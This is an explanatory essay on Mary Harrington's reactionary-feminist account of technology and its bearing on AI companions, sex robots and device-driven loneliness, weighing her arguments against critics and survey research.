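# Mary Harrington on AI companions, sex robots and machine-mediated relationships

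## Who is Mary Harrington, and what does she think technology has done to men and women?

Mary Harrington is a British writer on feminism, politics and technology. She is a contributing editor at the online magazine UnHerd and writes the Substack newsletter Reactionary Feminist. *Mary Harrington*, Sophie McBain's (2023) profile for the New Statesman, describes how she came to her views. Harrington grew up in the Home Counties and read English at Oxford. As a young woman she lived in communes, considered her gender fluid and for a while called herself Sebastian. She also co-founded a tech start-up with friends but left in 2008 after falling out with her best friend, and the company failed soon afterwards in the financial crisis. About eight years later the birth of her daughter almost killed her, and she began to doubt a feminism that prized independence. She started a blog, became an UnHerd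 columnist in 2019 and published her first book, *Feminism Against Progress*, in 2023. She has also written an essay on AI girlfriends and a Valentine's Day essay on devices and loneliness.

An AI companion is a chatbot that serves as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. People create them on platforms such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi (Marigold and Logel, 2026, *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling*). An AI girlfriend is an AI companion in the role of a female romantic or sexual partner. Companies usually sell AI girlfriends by subscription. A sex robot is a humanoid machine for sex, sometimes with conversational software.

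*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes AI companions as products that can commodify intimacy, turning affection into something people buy and sell. Harrington's account of how intimacy came to be sold begins about two centuries earlier, with the factory.

### Work leaves the home

Harrington had stopped believing in progress but still thought that women's political interests sometimes differ from men's. She explained in National Catholic Register's *Mary Harrington on Feminism, Motherhood, and the Myths of Progress* that this left her with a puzzle, because people so often cite feminism as the best proof of progress. She resolved it by retelling the history of the women's movement as a history of technology. In a passage that appears in EPPC's *The Case for Reactionary Feminism*, she writes that some things get better while others get worse, and that a change mostly looks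 like progress to people who ignore its downsides, but she does not claim that life was once perfect.

By Harrington's account, most women before industrialization worked in subsistence households, processing raw materials and making clothes while looking after children. Factories then took much of this work out of the home. Wives lost the economic importance that had counterbalanced their husbands' formal power, and the law gave them nothing to replace it. In *Did the Pill and the Digital World Fuel Transgenderism?*, Harrington told Katrina Trinko (2023) that a woman with a loving husband was probably all right, but one whose husband beat her or spent the money on drink had very little recourse.

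Harrington told Elayne Allen (2022), an editor at the journal Public Discourse, that women responded in two ways. What she calls the feminism of care defended the home and the dependence of the very young, the old and the sick. The feminism of freedom demanded property rights, legal personhood and entry to the market on men's terms. She thinks both had a case, but she objects that political theory modelled the free individual on a man, who never gets pregnant and has no infant to feed. She blames Rousseau for this. The vote and property rights brought women closer to that model, but reproduction still kept them from fitting it.

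So the main cause in her account is economic. Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Mary Harrington on the Family*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, remarked that her reactionary book cites Karl Polanyi with approval and rails against Adam Smith and Hayek. Polanyi, an economic historian, argued that modern markets had separated economic life from the social ties that once contained it. Harrington joked to McBain that some readers on the right might throw the book out of the window if they realised how Marxist her approach was.

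### The Pill and "Meat Lego"

The contraceptive Pill removed the remaining obstacle, and Harrington dates the end of feminism proper from its arrival and the legalisation of abortion.

Part of Harrington's argument is that the Pill broke with earlier medicine. A drug for a failing kidney tries to restore normal function, whereas the Pill interrupts a healthy function because the patient wants it to. She therefore calls the Pill the first technology of transhumanism, the project of using technology to improve on human nature rather than only repair it. She asked Trinko why doctors, having accepted that principle for fertility, should stop there.

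Harrington also argues that the Pill changed behaviour. It made casual sex far more likely, and because contraception sometimes fails, this led to more unwanted pregnancies, with abortion as the fallback. Following the legal scholar Erika Bachiochi, she argues that women's standing as full persons then came to depend on technology and on the right to refuse a dependent, which put freedom ahead of care. She uses the term "bio-libertarianism" for what has been called feminism since the 1960s, meaning the belief that people may modify their bodies as they see fit. She told the National Catholic Register that her alternative, reactionary feminism, starts from the premises that sex differences are real and politically important and that men and women need one another.

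Harrington uses the phrase "Meat Lego" for the bio-libertarian view of the body as a set of parts that a person can detach, swap and remodel, while the real self is separate from the body and controls it. She sometimes adds "Gnosticism", after the early Christian sects who held the material world to be evil. Her main example is gender surgery. She cites a clinician's remark that a patient who has had a mastectomy and later wants breasts can simply get some, and answers that an implant is not the same as the breast with which she fed her daughter. She also counts cosmetic surgery as Meat Lego. Her position on transgender people is the most disputed part of her work, and Schliesser strongly disagrees with it, but the idea of the body as separable parts does not depend on that example.

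In a talk on the book in Washington, Harrington argued that the attempt to free people from their nature fails: "It just re-orders that nature to the market." In her view, men and women still wanted different things in a mate after sex was separated from procreation, but businesses could now exploit those wants. She points to pornography and dating as multi-billion-dollar industries that have flourished while family formation collapsed. She also thinks class affects who is harmed. She told Allen that a rich woman can hire a surrogate and see none of the drawbacks, while a woman in Ukraine may find no work except as a surrogate.

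Harrington says the market affects men too, by pushing them towards becoming "mindless porn addicts". She admires the NoFap movement, an online community of young men who help each other give up pornography. She sees them as unplugging from "limbic capitalism", business that works on the brain's reward and emotion systems to keep customers hooked. This is the closest she comes in the interviews to the subject of AI girlfriends.

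It is unclear how much of this the Pill explains. The industries she names grew up alongside the internet, mass higher education and women's wages, and the order of events alone cannot separate these causes. One piece of her evidence is weak. She used Google's tool for counting words in digitised books and found that "sexual marketplace" was not a term before the 1960s, which she took to fit the timing of the Pill. But a word count only shows when a phrase came into use, and people paid for sex long before anyone used this one. She also found that "marriage marketplace" is much older, which fits her argument about industry better than her argument about contraception.

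### "Big Romance" and the case for marriage

Harrington explains the history of love in the same economic terms. When industrialisation took away wives' leverage, a woman's best protection was a husband who loved and respected her, so the companionate marriage became the ideal. Her model of such a husband is Mr Darcy, who is rich and appreciates Elizabeth Bennet's mind. Later, women gained the vote and their own earnings, and no longer needed a husband's love for protection. The ideal then drifted, she told Trinko, towards what sociologists call the self-expressive marriage, which exists for each partner's self-fulfilment and which either can end at any time for any reason. Harrington calls this ideal Big Romance and wants to abolish it.

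She objects to self-expressive marriage on practical grounds. It assumes that each partner could get by alone, and she doubts that people now in their early twenties can. She urges them to marry soon and to treat marriage as the start of adult life rather than its capstone, as many now do. Marriage should be "a covenant, not a contract", as she put it in Washington, and a good-enough marriage counts. She calls it the smallest unit of solidarity outside the market. *Mary Harrington on sex and the Pill, part II* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes the book's summary of what such a marriage is for, which does not include emotional fulfilment: "companionship, belonging, solidarity, and children."

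Harrington doesn't offer much of a programme. *The Reactionary Feminist vs. the Meat Legos*, in the Washington Free Beacon, reports that she calls her proposals a "speculative sketch", of most use to women young enough to still be deciding about marriage and children. She is not telling anyone to marry a person they don't care for or to stay with a violent one. She thinks these young women should also "rewild" sex, which means refusing the Pill and refusing men they would not trust without it. The example she gave her Washington audience of how this might change men involves only one couple. A young woman told her boyfriend, who had been living with his wealthy parents and dabbling in hobbies, that she wanted to come off the Pill and would not have an abortion. He began looking for better-paid work and a home of his own.

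### What follows for artificial partners

Harrington does not mention artificial partners in the Washington talk or in these interviews, but their place in her theory is fairly easy to infer. A relationship that meets her standard joins two people with bodies, who need things from each other and owe each other care even when it is tedious. An AI companion has no such needs and takes on no obligations, and its user can cancel the subscription. Better conversation or a more lifelike body would not change that. Reports of happy users would not persuade her much either, because she has already rejected emotional fulfilment as the measure of a marriage.

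Harrington's conversation with Trinko further supports this inference. She said that during her time as Sebastian, she had disliked asking old friends to see her differently, because their perceptions belonged to them. She argued that people who insist on controlling how someone else sees them can't have a relationship with that person, because they leave the other person no room to form one. She was talking about gender identity, but her description fits an AI companion that a user configures to admire him more exactly than it fits any friend, because the companion has no prior view of him to overrule.

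A chatbot that contradicted its user and kept to its own opinion of him might go some way towards passing the test about perception, but it would still fail the separate test about bodies and obligation. Anyone who accepts only the point about perception has reason to object to flattering software, but not to machines as such. The demand for obligation is harder to apply to AI companions. Harrington defends it with arguments about raising children and surviving hard times, and it is less clear what they prove about a widower who wants someone to talk to in the evening.

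### The next book

Harrington's second book, *The King and the Swarm*, concerns machines more directly. It is not out yet; Swift Press lists it for 3 June 2027, after an earlier listing gave 11 March. According to the publisher's description, she argues that the merger of humans and machines that futurists call the Singularity has already happened, through an always-on mesh of digital sensors that includes the phone in almost everyone's pocket. The description mentions effects on sex, family and consciousness, but not AI companions.

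Harrington's essay of the same title, *The King and the Swarm* (First Things, August/September 2025), gives some idea of the direction. It argues that mass reading formed the rational, self-governing citizens on whom democracy depends, that scrolling is undoing them, and that rule by a human leader may be better than rule by a headless "swarm" of officials and algorithms. The essay does not discuss AI companions, but it says a swarm "cannot feel anything at all, least of all friendship", and it rests its hopes for good government on a human heart that can. Harrington is writing about bureaucracies there, but she probably thinks friendship in private life requires a human heart too.

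### Critics, and her answers

Helen Roy's *Hunting for Harmony* (2023), in the Claremont Review of Books, is the most sympathetic of the longer reviews. Roy thinks the book centres on the bond between mother and child, and calls the whole project an ode to it. She credits Harrington with turning men and women away from fighting each other and towards a common enemy, the "Cyborg Theocracy", which Roy describes as the unbounded encroachment of technology on human intimacy in all its forms. On that reading, sex robots are one case of this encroachment and hardly need a separate argument.

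Schliesser objects to what Harrington's theory leaves out. He writes that she stresses men's greater physical strength but denies that economic, legal or political inequality is a fundamental cause of what has gone wrong between the sexes, and that her evidence of women's equality comes mostly from professional work. He also says she ignores the Pill's possible medical benefits and avoids the welfare policies her analysis seems to call for. He cannot tell who would look after the elderly and disabled if households revolved around parenting and work. This question matters a good deal here because people outside such households may have the most reason to try a machine companion.

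Klemperer and Jones argue in *Liberalism's own monster* (2023), published in the left-wing journal Renewal, that Harrington's book rests on a false choice between liberals who will use any technology for self-fulfilment and conservatives who would turn back. They say that one can distrust the big technology companies without rejecting modernity, and that women who dislike the Pill's side effects can use another contraceptive. They accuse Harrington of "deliberate ignorance" of this last possibility. They also find her politically timid, because she calls abortion the keystone of the order she hates but says she would not remove access to it, and because they think her remedies amount to lifestyle advice.

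Their point about technology companies is the most damaging for an argument about artificial partners. If it holds, a critic can oppose manipulative companion apps on ordinary consumer-protection grounds without relying on Harrington's history of the sexes. Spiked's *The reactionary turn against the sexual revolution* (2023) makes the liberal objection that freedom from unwanted pregnancy gave women access to work and university as well as sexual freedom. Harrington partly agrees. She told Trinko that she has benefited overall from women's new opportunities and would not want to roll them back.

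She does not seem to have answered Schliesser or Klemperer and Jones directly, but she had faced similar complaints in earlier interviews. She told Allen that she is no technological determinist, that she is "permanently welded to the internet", and that nobody can uninvent digital or reproductive technology. "The only way out is through," she said, by which she meant using the tools deliberately and considering whom they harm. This answers the charge that she wants to go back to the land, but not the point about other contraceptives.

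McBain, who had lived for years in Middle Eastern societies organised much as Harrington recommends, raised a different objection: she had seen that even contented wives there had less freedom to choose another life. Harrington replied that sometimes there are no good solutions and certainly no universal ones, and that she goes back and forth on many of these questions. McBain then asked whether reactionary feminists claim to know women's interests better than women do. "You don't have to listen to me," Harrington said, adding that she writes as a counterweight to the dominant liberal view because she thinks the trade-offs have not been discussed seriously enough.

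## What does she say about AI girlfriends and sex robots?

Harrington has written less about artificial partners than one would expect from her theory. She does not appear to have published an essay on sex robots, the companion app Replika or chatbot erotica, though part of her newsletter is open only to paying readers. She probably wrote the essay on AI girlfriends that RealClearBooks excerpted in February 2023 as *AI "Girlfriends"*, but the excerpt has no byline.

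The full title continues "Male Emancipation at Last?", and Harrington often discusses emancipation by machine. She told Sebastian Morello, in *The Reactionary Feminist Fight against Cyborg Theocracy*, that the order she opposes comes from the belief that people are "most emancipated" when technology guarantees their freedom. An AI girlfriend that set men free would be a good example. This evidence is circumstantial, and another writer could have made the same connection.

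### Freedom from desire

The writer describes how an AI girlfriend might look to "someone with this mindset". Such a person could see her as "genuinely emancipatory for men", because she frees them from an ancient vulnerability to their desire for women and from the chaos it can produce. The writer, who mentions not being male, can't vouch for the feeling but has noticed it among male acquaintances and finds it in myths from many cultures. The example is the Judgement of Paris, in which Zeus has a Trojan prince decide which of three goddesses is the most beautiful. The excerpt ends before the outcome, but in the usual version Aphrodite wins by promising Paris the most beautiful woman alive, Helen, who is already married, and the Trojan War follows. The excerpt doesn't show whether the writer accepts the argument, although "this mindset" and the question mark in the title suggest some distance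 from it.

The argument has a gap, whoever made it. A man with an AI girlfriend still feels desire, but he directs it at something that will not turn him down or leave him. He now depends on the company that runs the software instead of on a particular woman's answer.

The philosopher Kathleen Stock described what this can be like in an essay for UnHerd (2023) the following month. Travis Butterworth, who owns a leather shop in Denver, thought of his Replika chatbot, Lily Rose, as his wife. When the company suddenly removed its chatbots' capacity for erotic roleplay, he told a journalist that Lily Rose was "a shell of her former self" and that it broke his heart that she knew it. He was overjoyed when the company restored the function four days later, which Stock drily likened to a wife calling off a sex strike.

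A husband whose wife refuses him can at least ask her why, but Butterworth could only wait for Replika to change its policy. He would not have had this problem with a chatbot that ran on his own computer, so his story is more an argument against renting an AI girlfriend from a company than against having one.

### The duck and the loom

In a signed UnHerd essay about humanoid machines in general, Harrington (2022) responded to Ai-Da, a lifelike robot that had "addressed" the House of Lords on technology and the creative industries and had reportedly terrified some of the peers. She thinks they were worrying about the wrong thing, because lifelike machines divert attention from the real threat, which comes from duller machines.

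She argues this from the history of automata. In 1770 the court of Empress Maria Theresa marvelled at the Mechanical Turk, a life-size figure that beat people at chess because a man was hiding inside it. Some decades earlier the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had delighted another court with a mechanical duck that flapped, quacked and seemed to defecate. In 1745 Vaucanson also invented an automated loom, one of a line of machines that eventually destroyed the livelihood of the English hand-loom weavers. Harrington quotes Marx's judgment that history shows no tragedy more horrible than theirs.

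Her modern counterpart to the loom is Quinn, a customer-service robot for hotel front desks. A chain can install Quinns in place of salaried receptionists and keep a few remote operators for difficult questions. She regards the supermarket self-checkout as a clumsier version that hands part of the work to the customer. The remaining workers have to adapt to the machine, as in Amazon's warehouses, and some do work that customers believe a machine is doing. Companies that want to look advanced have even hired people to impersonate chatbots.

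Her claim most relevant to intimacy is a prediction that automation will make human contact a luxury, just as mechanical weaving made cloth cheap and hand-woven cloth a luxury. She points out that since hotels went "contactless" during the Covid pandemic, the travel trade has begun to sell human assistance as a luxury. The essay ends with human warmth becoming "a premium extra, for the lucky few."

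Harrington doesn't apply any of this to sex, but it is easy to do so. The expensive, uncanny sex robot would be the duck, and the loom would be something cheaper and plainer that millions of people could use on their phones. Later products fit this fairly well. Parmy Olson (2025), in *'Oh, Ani!'*, reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had added two companions to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious girl drawn like a manga character. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon offer "erotica for verified adults". Neither product needs a body, and Ani doesn't look like a real woman.

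Harrington also wrote that the machines companies roll out at scale "don't bother aiming for verisimilitude". That is true of Ani's face but not of conversation, since AI companions appeal to people largely because they write back as a person would. She published the essay about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the front desk and the self-checkout were more natural examples than they are now. Sohrab Ahmari's *ChatGPT will kill our erotic imagination* (2025), also for UnHerd, responds to Altman's announcement with nearly the opposite argument. It draws on the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's idea of hyperreality, in which simulations become "more real than the real". Ahmari sees the convincing simulation itself as the danger, whereas Harrington in 2022 thought it mostly a distraction.

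The claim about luxury is harder to apply to love. A hotel replaces its receptionist to save a salary, but nobody pays a girlfriend a salary. The mechanism works well for company that people already pay for, such as care, therapy or sex work, where a cheap machine could leave the human version to the rich. Harrington would need a different mechanism to show that girlfriends will become a luxury too, perhaps that men who have a machine stop courting women, but the essay does not supply one.

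Harrington says in a two-word aside that machines won't become sentient. She gives no reason for this claim, and her argument about work and price doesn't depend on it. The claim would matter much more to an argument that AI companions cannot take part in a relationship because they have no needs of their own.

### What the companies are selling

Harrington's general view of the market implies that artificial partners are commercial substitutes for something people used to give each other. Writers who share little of her politics have reached similar conclusions, and some of their evidence comes from the business itself. Matt O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, quoted a specialist who explained OpenAI's plan by saying that ChatGPT subscriptions were not "really earning much" and that erotic content would "bring them quick money". This is an outsider's plausible guess at the company's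 motives.

Muldoon and Parke call the resulting condition "cruel companionship". They adapt the theorist Lauren Berlant's term "cruel optimism", which describes an attachment to something that gets in the way of the good life it seems to promise. A lonely person who grows deeply attached to an AI companion may be in this position, comforted by a product whose maker profits from the loneliness. Muldoon and Parke blame emotionally manipulative design and the racial and gender stereotypes that shape how the characters look and behave.

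Their criticisms depend on features that a company could change. A designer could remove the manipulation and the stereotypes, and a charity could give the software away, which would remove the objection to selling it. Harrington's objection would still apply, because the user would still have a companion that needs nothing from him. Her case is therefore broader than theirs but harder to defend, since she has to explain what is wrong with a free and honest chatbot that its user likes.

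Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, come closer to the theme of the 2023 excerpt. They argue that AI romance systems treat users as consumers and offer them "relational invulnerability" and control over a digital partner, who is usually feminine. The excerpt describes much the same freedom from the man's side. Holdier and Weirich argue that selling it objectifies and subordinates real women.

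Holdier and Weirich reach that answer through speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering or passing sentence. Feminist philosophers had already used the theory to argue that pornography subordinates women as well as depicting them. Holdier and Weirich acknowledge that a chatbot's output may not be speech at all, so they look to the framework around it. They argue that a system that invites a customer to have a partner he controls communicates an unjust view of intimate relationships, whatever the chatbot writes. By making such control seem normal, the system affects women who have never used it.

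It is a clever way round the problem, but I doubt it establishes subordination. A judge's words can change someone's legal standing because the judge has authority, but it isn't clear what authority an app has over how men regard women. Some users may also treat the controls like those of a video game and draw no lesson from them.

In her remarks to Trinko about control, Harrington is concerned with damage to the relationship itself, whereas Holdier and Weirich focus on harm to women outside it. The two complaints are compatible but call for different evidence. By Harrington's standard, a man who harmed nobody with his AI girlfriend would still have gone wrong.

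The feminist case against sex robots is older than either argument. *The disturbing allure of sex robots* (Bindel, 2025), a Spectator article on the work of academic Kathleen Richardson, begins with the campaign against pornography that feminists and Christian moralists fought and lost in the 1970s and 1980s. Seen this way, the sex robot is another product of an industry that feminists already had reasons to oppose. Harrington's account of pornography as a business that exploits male desire would fit this history, and would give her grounds to object to sex robots even without her theory of marriage.

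### AI boyfriends

The 2023 excerpt is about men, and most of the critics also have a male customer in mind. The internet-culture writer Katherine Dee thinks this is a mistake in *Why more women will have AI boyfriends* (2024). If the prediction in her title is right, men's vulnerability to women's beauty cannot explain most of the demand.

Dee also disagrees about what the users are doing. She compares AI companions to online role-play, in which friends take turns building a fictional world, and imagines the best case as "a fuller, more robust expression of creativity". She says people already use companions this way, especially AI boyfriends. If so, a woman who writes a romance with a chatbot might be more like a novelist than a wife, and it would be odd to accuse her of replacing a husband.

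Some users surely do treat it as a game. Butterworth's grief suggests he did not, and the same app can serve both kinds of user. Dee's comparison also leaves out the other player, who matters to Harrington. In the role-play Dee starts from, that player is a friend who has her own ideas and has chosen to spend her evening this way. With a chatbot, the story may be just as good, but the user no longer shares it with another person.

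The Blaze's *More people want romance with robots and cartoons* also says that AI boyfriends will probably present "a more complex challenge" than AI girlfriends. It traces the fear of artificial lovers from the myth of Pygmalion, who loved a statue, through the 1886 novel *The Future Eve* to the films *Lars and the Real Girl* and *Her*. In all four, a man loves an artificial woman, which may be one reason critics still tend to use men as their example.

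Harrington's theory could accommodate AI boyfriends fairly easily. In her history of Big Romance, women long for a man who appreciates their minds, and an attentive, articulate chatbot comes fairly close to a romantic hero like Mr Darcy. AI boyfriends may even fit her theory better than AI girlfriends do, though she would have to drop the suggestion, if she made it, that the appeal lies in escaping the power of the other sex.

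### The case for artificial partners

The most confident advocate is David Levy, an entrepreneur and international master of chess. UnHerd's *Do androids dream of electric sheets* (2019) describes his keynote speech at a December 2016 congress on love and sex with robots at Goldsmiths, University of London. Levy promised a robot that would be loving, truthful, respectful, "uncomplaining, complimentary" and pleasant to talk to, and would share its owner's sense of humour. He has long predicted that people will legally marry robots by 2050.

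Everything on Levy's list is something the robot does for its owner. He could fairly reply that plenty of human spouses are neither loving nor respectful, and that some people have no prospect of a spouse at all. But his promise is in tension with his prediction. Marriage law now requires two parties who can consent and take on duties. A robot that could consent could also refuse, complain or ask for a divorce, which would leave its owner as vulnerable as any other husband. If the manufacturer guarantees that it will never do these things, it is hard to see how it could meaningfully consent.

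Prospect's *Intimacy rebooted* makes a more modest defence of sex technology, and presents sex robots as a late and rather conspicuous addition to a very old practice. It begins with a carved phallus that archaeologists found in a layer of ash left by early modern humans, and observes that the essential form of the sex toy has changed very little in the millennia since, although the materials have changed. Designers can now use smart fabrics, soft plastics and electronics that respond to the user's heart rate, and most of the results would pass for ornaments on a shelf.

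The long history of sex toys is a good answer to the claim that using objects for sex is a modern corruption, but it is a weaker defense of AI girlfriends. A vibrator that looks like an ornament doesn't imitate a person, and its owner can use it alone or with a partner without confusing it with one. Harrington's theory gives her little reason to single out such a device unless it starts to take a partner's place, which is the role AI girlfriends are sold to fill.

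Some users may want an AI companion to help them cope, rather than to serve as a spouse or a toy. openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026), a podcast with Kate Devlin, who studies sex and robots, asks whether people are losing their grip on human connection "or just finding new ways to cope". Coping is a much lower standard than Levy's. An AI companion could meet it without being loving or truthful, as long as it didn't make its user less able to find human company.

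## Why does she think digital devices make people lonelier?

Harrington (2024) answers this question in *The curse of Valentine's Day*, an UnHerd essay published on 14 February. It is about machine-mediated relationships, in which people reach each other through a device or platform, and does not discuss AI girlfriends. She begins with Chaucer's *Parlement of Foules*, in which birds find their mates on St Valentine's Day with Nature's help. She thinks lonely people now make a mistake by turning to technology instead.

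Harrington thinks people like digital devices for "not their social but their antisocial nature". A phone frees its users from the place they are in and the people they are with, and offers them a world closer to their own tastes. She compares using a phone to find company to living in a converted train carriage, which is possible but goes against the carriage's purpose.

In the rest of her argument, loneliness and device use reinforce each other. Each user enters a private world that shuts out the people nearby. As more people do this, real-world social life shrinks and there are fewer chances to meet anyone. People who want company then look for it on their devices, which draws them further into their private worlds.

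Harrington says that digital technologies "colonise and replace" the real world rather than mediate it. She means that they move into times and places that people used to share, and the older ways of doing things then decay. Dating sites, for example, now introduce more couples than real-world social networks do. She also says that Gen Z, the generation born since the internet became ubiquitous, is the loneliest in history and especially short of "fringe friends", the occasional acquaintances who might once have introduced someone to a future spouse.

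If she is right, loneliness is partly a collective problem. A person who puts his phone away at a party gains little if everyone else is looking at theirs.

### Goggles and phones

Apple had just launched the Vision Pro, goggles that project digital displays, visible only to the wearer, onto whatever the wearer is looking at. Viral videos showed people apparently using them in a self-driving car or while walking a robotic dog. Harrington knows the videos were staged but thinks viewers were right to feel queasy, because an onlooker sees only a person with covered eyes responding to nothing. She thinks smartphones do the same thing less visibly and to far more people.

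She cites marriage as evidence, saying that a third of married Americans complain that their spouse is often on the phone when they would rather do something together. *More Scrolling, More Marital Problems* (Wang and Toscano, 2023), an Institute for Family Studies report based on a survey of 2,000 married couples aged 18 to 55, gives a closely matching figure of 37%. Of those who made this complaint, 59% were very happy with their marriage, compared with 81% of the others, and 26% thought it might end in divorce, compared with 7%. The link held after the researchers controlled for age, income, education and children. But Wang and Toscano admit that unhappy spouses may pick up their phones to avoid each other, and they think phone use and unhappiness most likely make each other worse.

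Later research finds the same association, though it is fairly modest. *A meta-analytic study of partner phubbing and its antecedents and consequences* (Ni, Ahrari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 52 studies with 19,698 participants. "Phubbing" means snubbing someone in favour of a phone. Its correlation with relationship satisfaction was about −0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in satisfaction. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they can't show which came first. In a two-week study of 173 couples, which Florida Tech describes, people felt worse about the relationship when they noticed more interruptions from technology. But people who are already annoyed with their partner may be quicker to notice the partner's phone use.

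An experiment offers better evidence for the displacement step in Harrington's loop, in which phones take up time people would otherwise spend together. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants' attention, mental health and well-being improved. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, the researchers attributed the gains in well-being to more time spent exercising, being in nature and socialising in person. The experiment also suggests that one person can benefit without waiting for everyone else to log off.

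Participants gave up feeds, news and browsing on their phones and did better, but the app still let them call and text friends. That is awkward for Harrington's claim that the appeal of digital devices is "without exception" antisocial. The trial fits a narrower claim, that some uses of a phone take the place of time with other people while others help to arrange it.

Few people found the change easy. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that only 57% of participants installed the app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. Harrington says she has no easy answer to the problem and finds putting her own phone down "a constant struggle".

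### Does loneliness come first?

Loneliness may lead people to use their devices more. Fam and Männikkö (2025), in *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use*, tested this with 26 studies that followed 24,798 people over time. After adjusting for earlier levels of each problem, they found that loneliness predicted later problematic media use about as weakly as problematic use predicted later loneliness, with both effects at about 0.10. The correlations were nearly three times as large without that adjustment, so studies that don't make it probably exaggerate the effect.

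An effect in both directions fits Harrington's argument quite well, since the loop she describes already has lonely people turning to their devices. But she writes that people are becoming "lonelier in direct proportion to how fully we embrace the digital illusion", and a coefficient of 0.10 is far weaker than that suggests. The studies also measured compulsive or harmful use rather than ordinary use, and many of the participants were students or adolescents.

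Wealth could explain some of the pattern Harrington describes. She notes that single-person households are a marker of rich societies, that only Stockholm has more of them than London, and that the first place to declare loneliness a public health emergency was a Californian county containing part of Silicon Valley. But rich people can afford both gadgets and a home of their own, so device use and living alone could rise together without one causing the other. Many people who live alone are also not lonely. The county's declaration shows that local politicians were worried about loneliness, but not that residents were lonelier than people elsewhere.

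Within a country, though, money seems to protect people. Wang and Toscano found that 44% of lower-income spouses complained about a partner's screen use, compared with 31% of higher-income ones. That gap is hard to explain if wealth causes the whole problem, and it fits Harrington's earlier prediction that human contact will become a luxury.

Older people are the clearest counterexample. In *Smartphone behavior and loneliness among older couples in China*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 couples in Chengdu, all smartphone users aged 60 or over. Those who spent more time on their phones, or used them more skilfully, tended to be less lonely. Wives were also less lonely when their husbands spent more time on their phones, the reverse of what the American surveys of annoyed spouses suggest, although the statistical model for hours of use fitted the data poorly. The survey can't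 establish cause, since people with plenty of friends have more reason to use their phones. Huang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,318 middle-aged Japanese adults in which those who used their phones for social reasons were less lonely, while those who used them to pass the time were lonelier.

Distance and disability raise a similar problem for her first step. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that phones help couples who live far apart to stay close. Someone housebound by illness has no roomful of people to withdraw from, and a video call may be her only company that day. Harrington could accept these cases as exceptions and still be right about most users, but she would have to drop the words "without exception".

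### Couples who met online

Harrington accepts that many happy couples met online, but adds that studies suggest relationships that begin online are somewhat less stable and satisfying than those that begin through friends. She was probably thinking of Liesel Sharabi and Elizabeth Dorrance-Hall's survey of 923 married Americans, about half of whom had met their spouse online. *Online dating's long-term effects on marital outcomes explored in recent study* (Dolan, 2023) had described the research two months earlier. The marriages that began online scored lower on both satisfaction and stability, though still above the midpoint of the scales. The comparison group included people who had met their spouse through work or college as well as through friends, so the study does not quite support her contrast.

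The researchers attributed the gap partly to stigma and to weaker approval from friends and family. If they are right, part of the gap comes from other people's attitudes and may fade as online dating becomes normal. PsyPost reports another study in which married couples who had met online did worse only if they did not share or discuss their relationship on social media. This result is odd for Harrington because a platform may have supplied some of the social support these couples lacked.

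Earlier studies had found more favourable results for online dating. The psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues surveyed 19,131 people who had married between 2005 and 2012, and found that marriages that began online were more satisfying and less likely to break up. The dating site eHarmony paid for the research, although Live Science's *Online Dating* notes that independent statisticians oversaw the data and that the company agreed to let the results be published whatever they were. Rosenfeld, in *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet*, followed couples over time and found that meeting online did not predict a break-up, and that heterosexual couples who met online married sooner.

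The largest recent study slightly supports Harrington's view. *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, published by Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues in August 2025, covers 6,646 people with partners in 50 countries. Among those whose relationships began since 2010, average satisfaction was 4.20 out of 5 for people who met online and 4.28 for people who met offline. Intimacy, passion and commitment showed similar gaps. Kowal and colleagues describe the effects as small to medium, which seems to overstate a difference of 0.08 points. They suggest that the results have worsened since Cacioppo's study because swiping apps, which encourage quick judgments and casual relationships, have displaced the older dating websites.

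All these studies compare couples with other couples. But a lonely single person deciding whether to join a dating site is choosing between a relationship that may be very slightly less satisfying and perhaps no relationship at all. To show that dating sites make people lonelier, Harrington would need evidence that they reduce the number of people who find a partner, and none of this research provides it.

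### The silent disco

The week before the essay appeared, Canterbury Cathedral held a silent disco, where people dance to music played through headphones. Harrington, who describes herself as a "(now very) ex-raver", contrasts it with an ordinary rave. Ravers also depend on machinery, but they all hear the same sound and can at least shout to one another. At a silent disco, people have to take off their headphones and lose the music to hear each other. Without headphones, Harrington sees only a crowd twitching to signals she can't hear.

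Her religious objection follows from the Christian doctrine of the incarnation, that God became a human being with a body. In Holy Communion believers gather and physically share in the body and blood of Christ. Harrington calls the disco blasphemy because she thinks it parodies this by offering an escape from solitude through a headset. She sees the same error in the bishops who accepted "Zoom church" in 2020 and preached about incarnation to a virtual congregation. Churches have long taken communion to the homes of parishioners who are too ill to attend, which suits Harrington's view better than the Zoom services a defender might propose for them.

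She also claims that Christians were angry about this escape from reality rather than the drink or the music. The protesters' own words mostly suggest otherwise. Cajetan Skowronski, a Roman Catholic layman, organised the petition *Anglican Deans, Stop turning our Great Cathedrals into Nightclubs* (2023), which complains about alcohol and 1990s pop and concedes that "everyone likes a Silent Disco, but its place is in a nightclub". A later update objects to club nights at Peterborough Cathedral that were not silent. Skowronski did write elsewhere that the dancers were "atomised by technology", a phrase which appears in Church Times' *Silent discos and luxury retreats are needed to restore Canterbury's finances* (2024), but he was just as unhappy about the bar.

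The Dean, David Monteith, defended the event on other grounds. The cathedral cost £30,000 a day to run, its income had fallen by £1 million a year since the pandemic, and he saw a "gentle evangelistic dimension" in bringing in new people. He also cited King David dancing before the Lord, according to National Catholic Register's *Canterbury Cathedral's 'Rave in the Nave' Draws the Ire of Believers*. None of this answers Harrington's objection, which is to the headphones, not the dancing.

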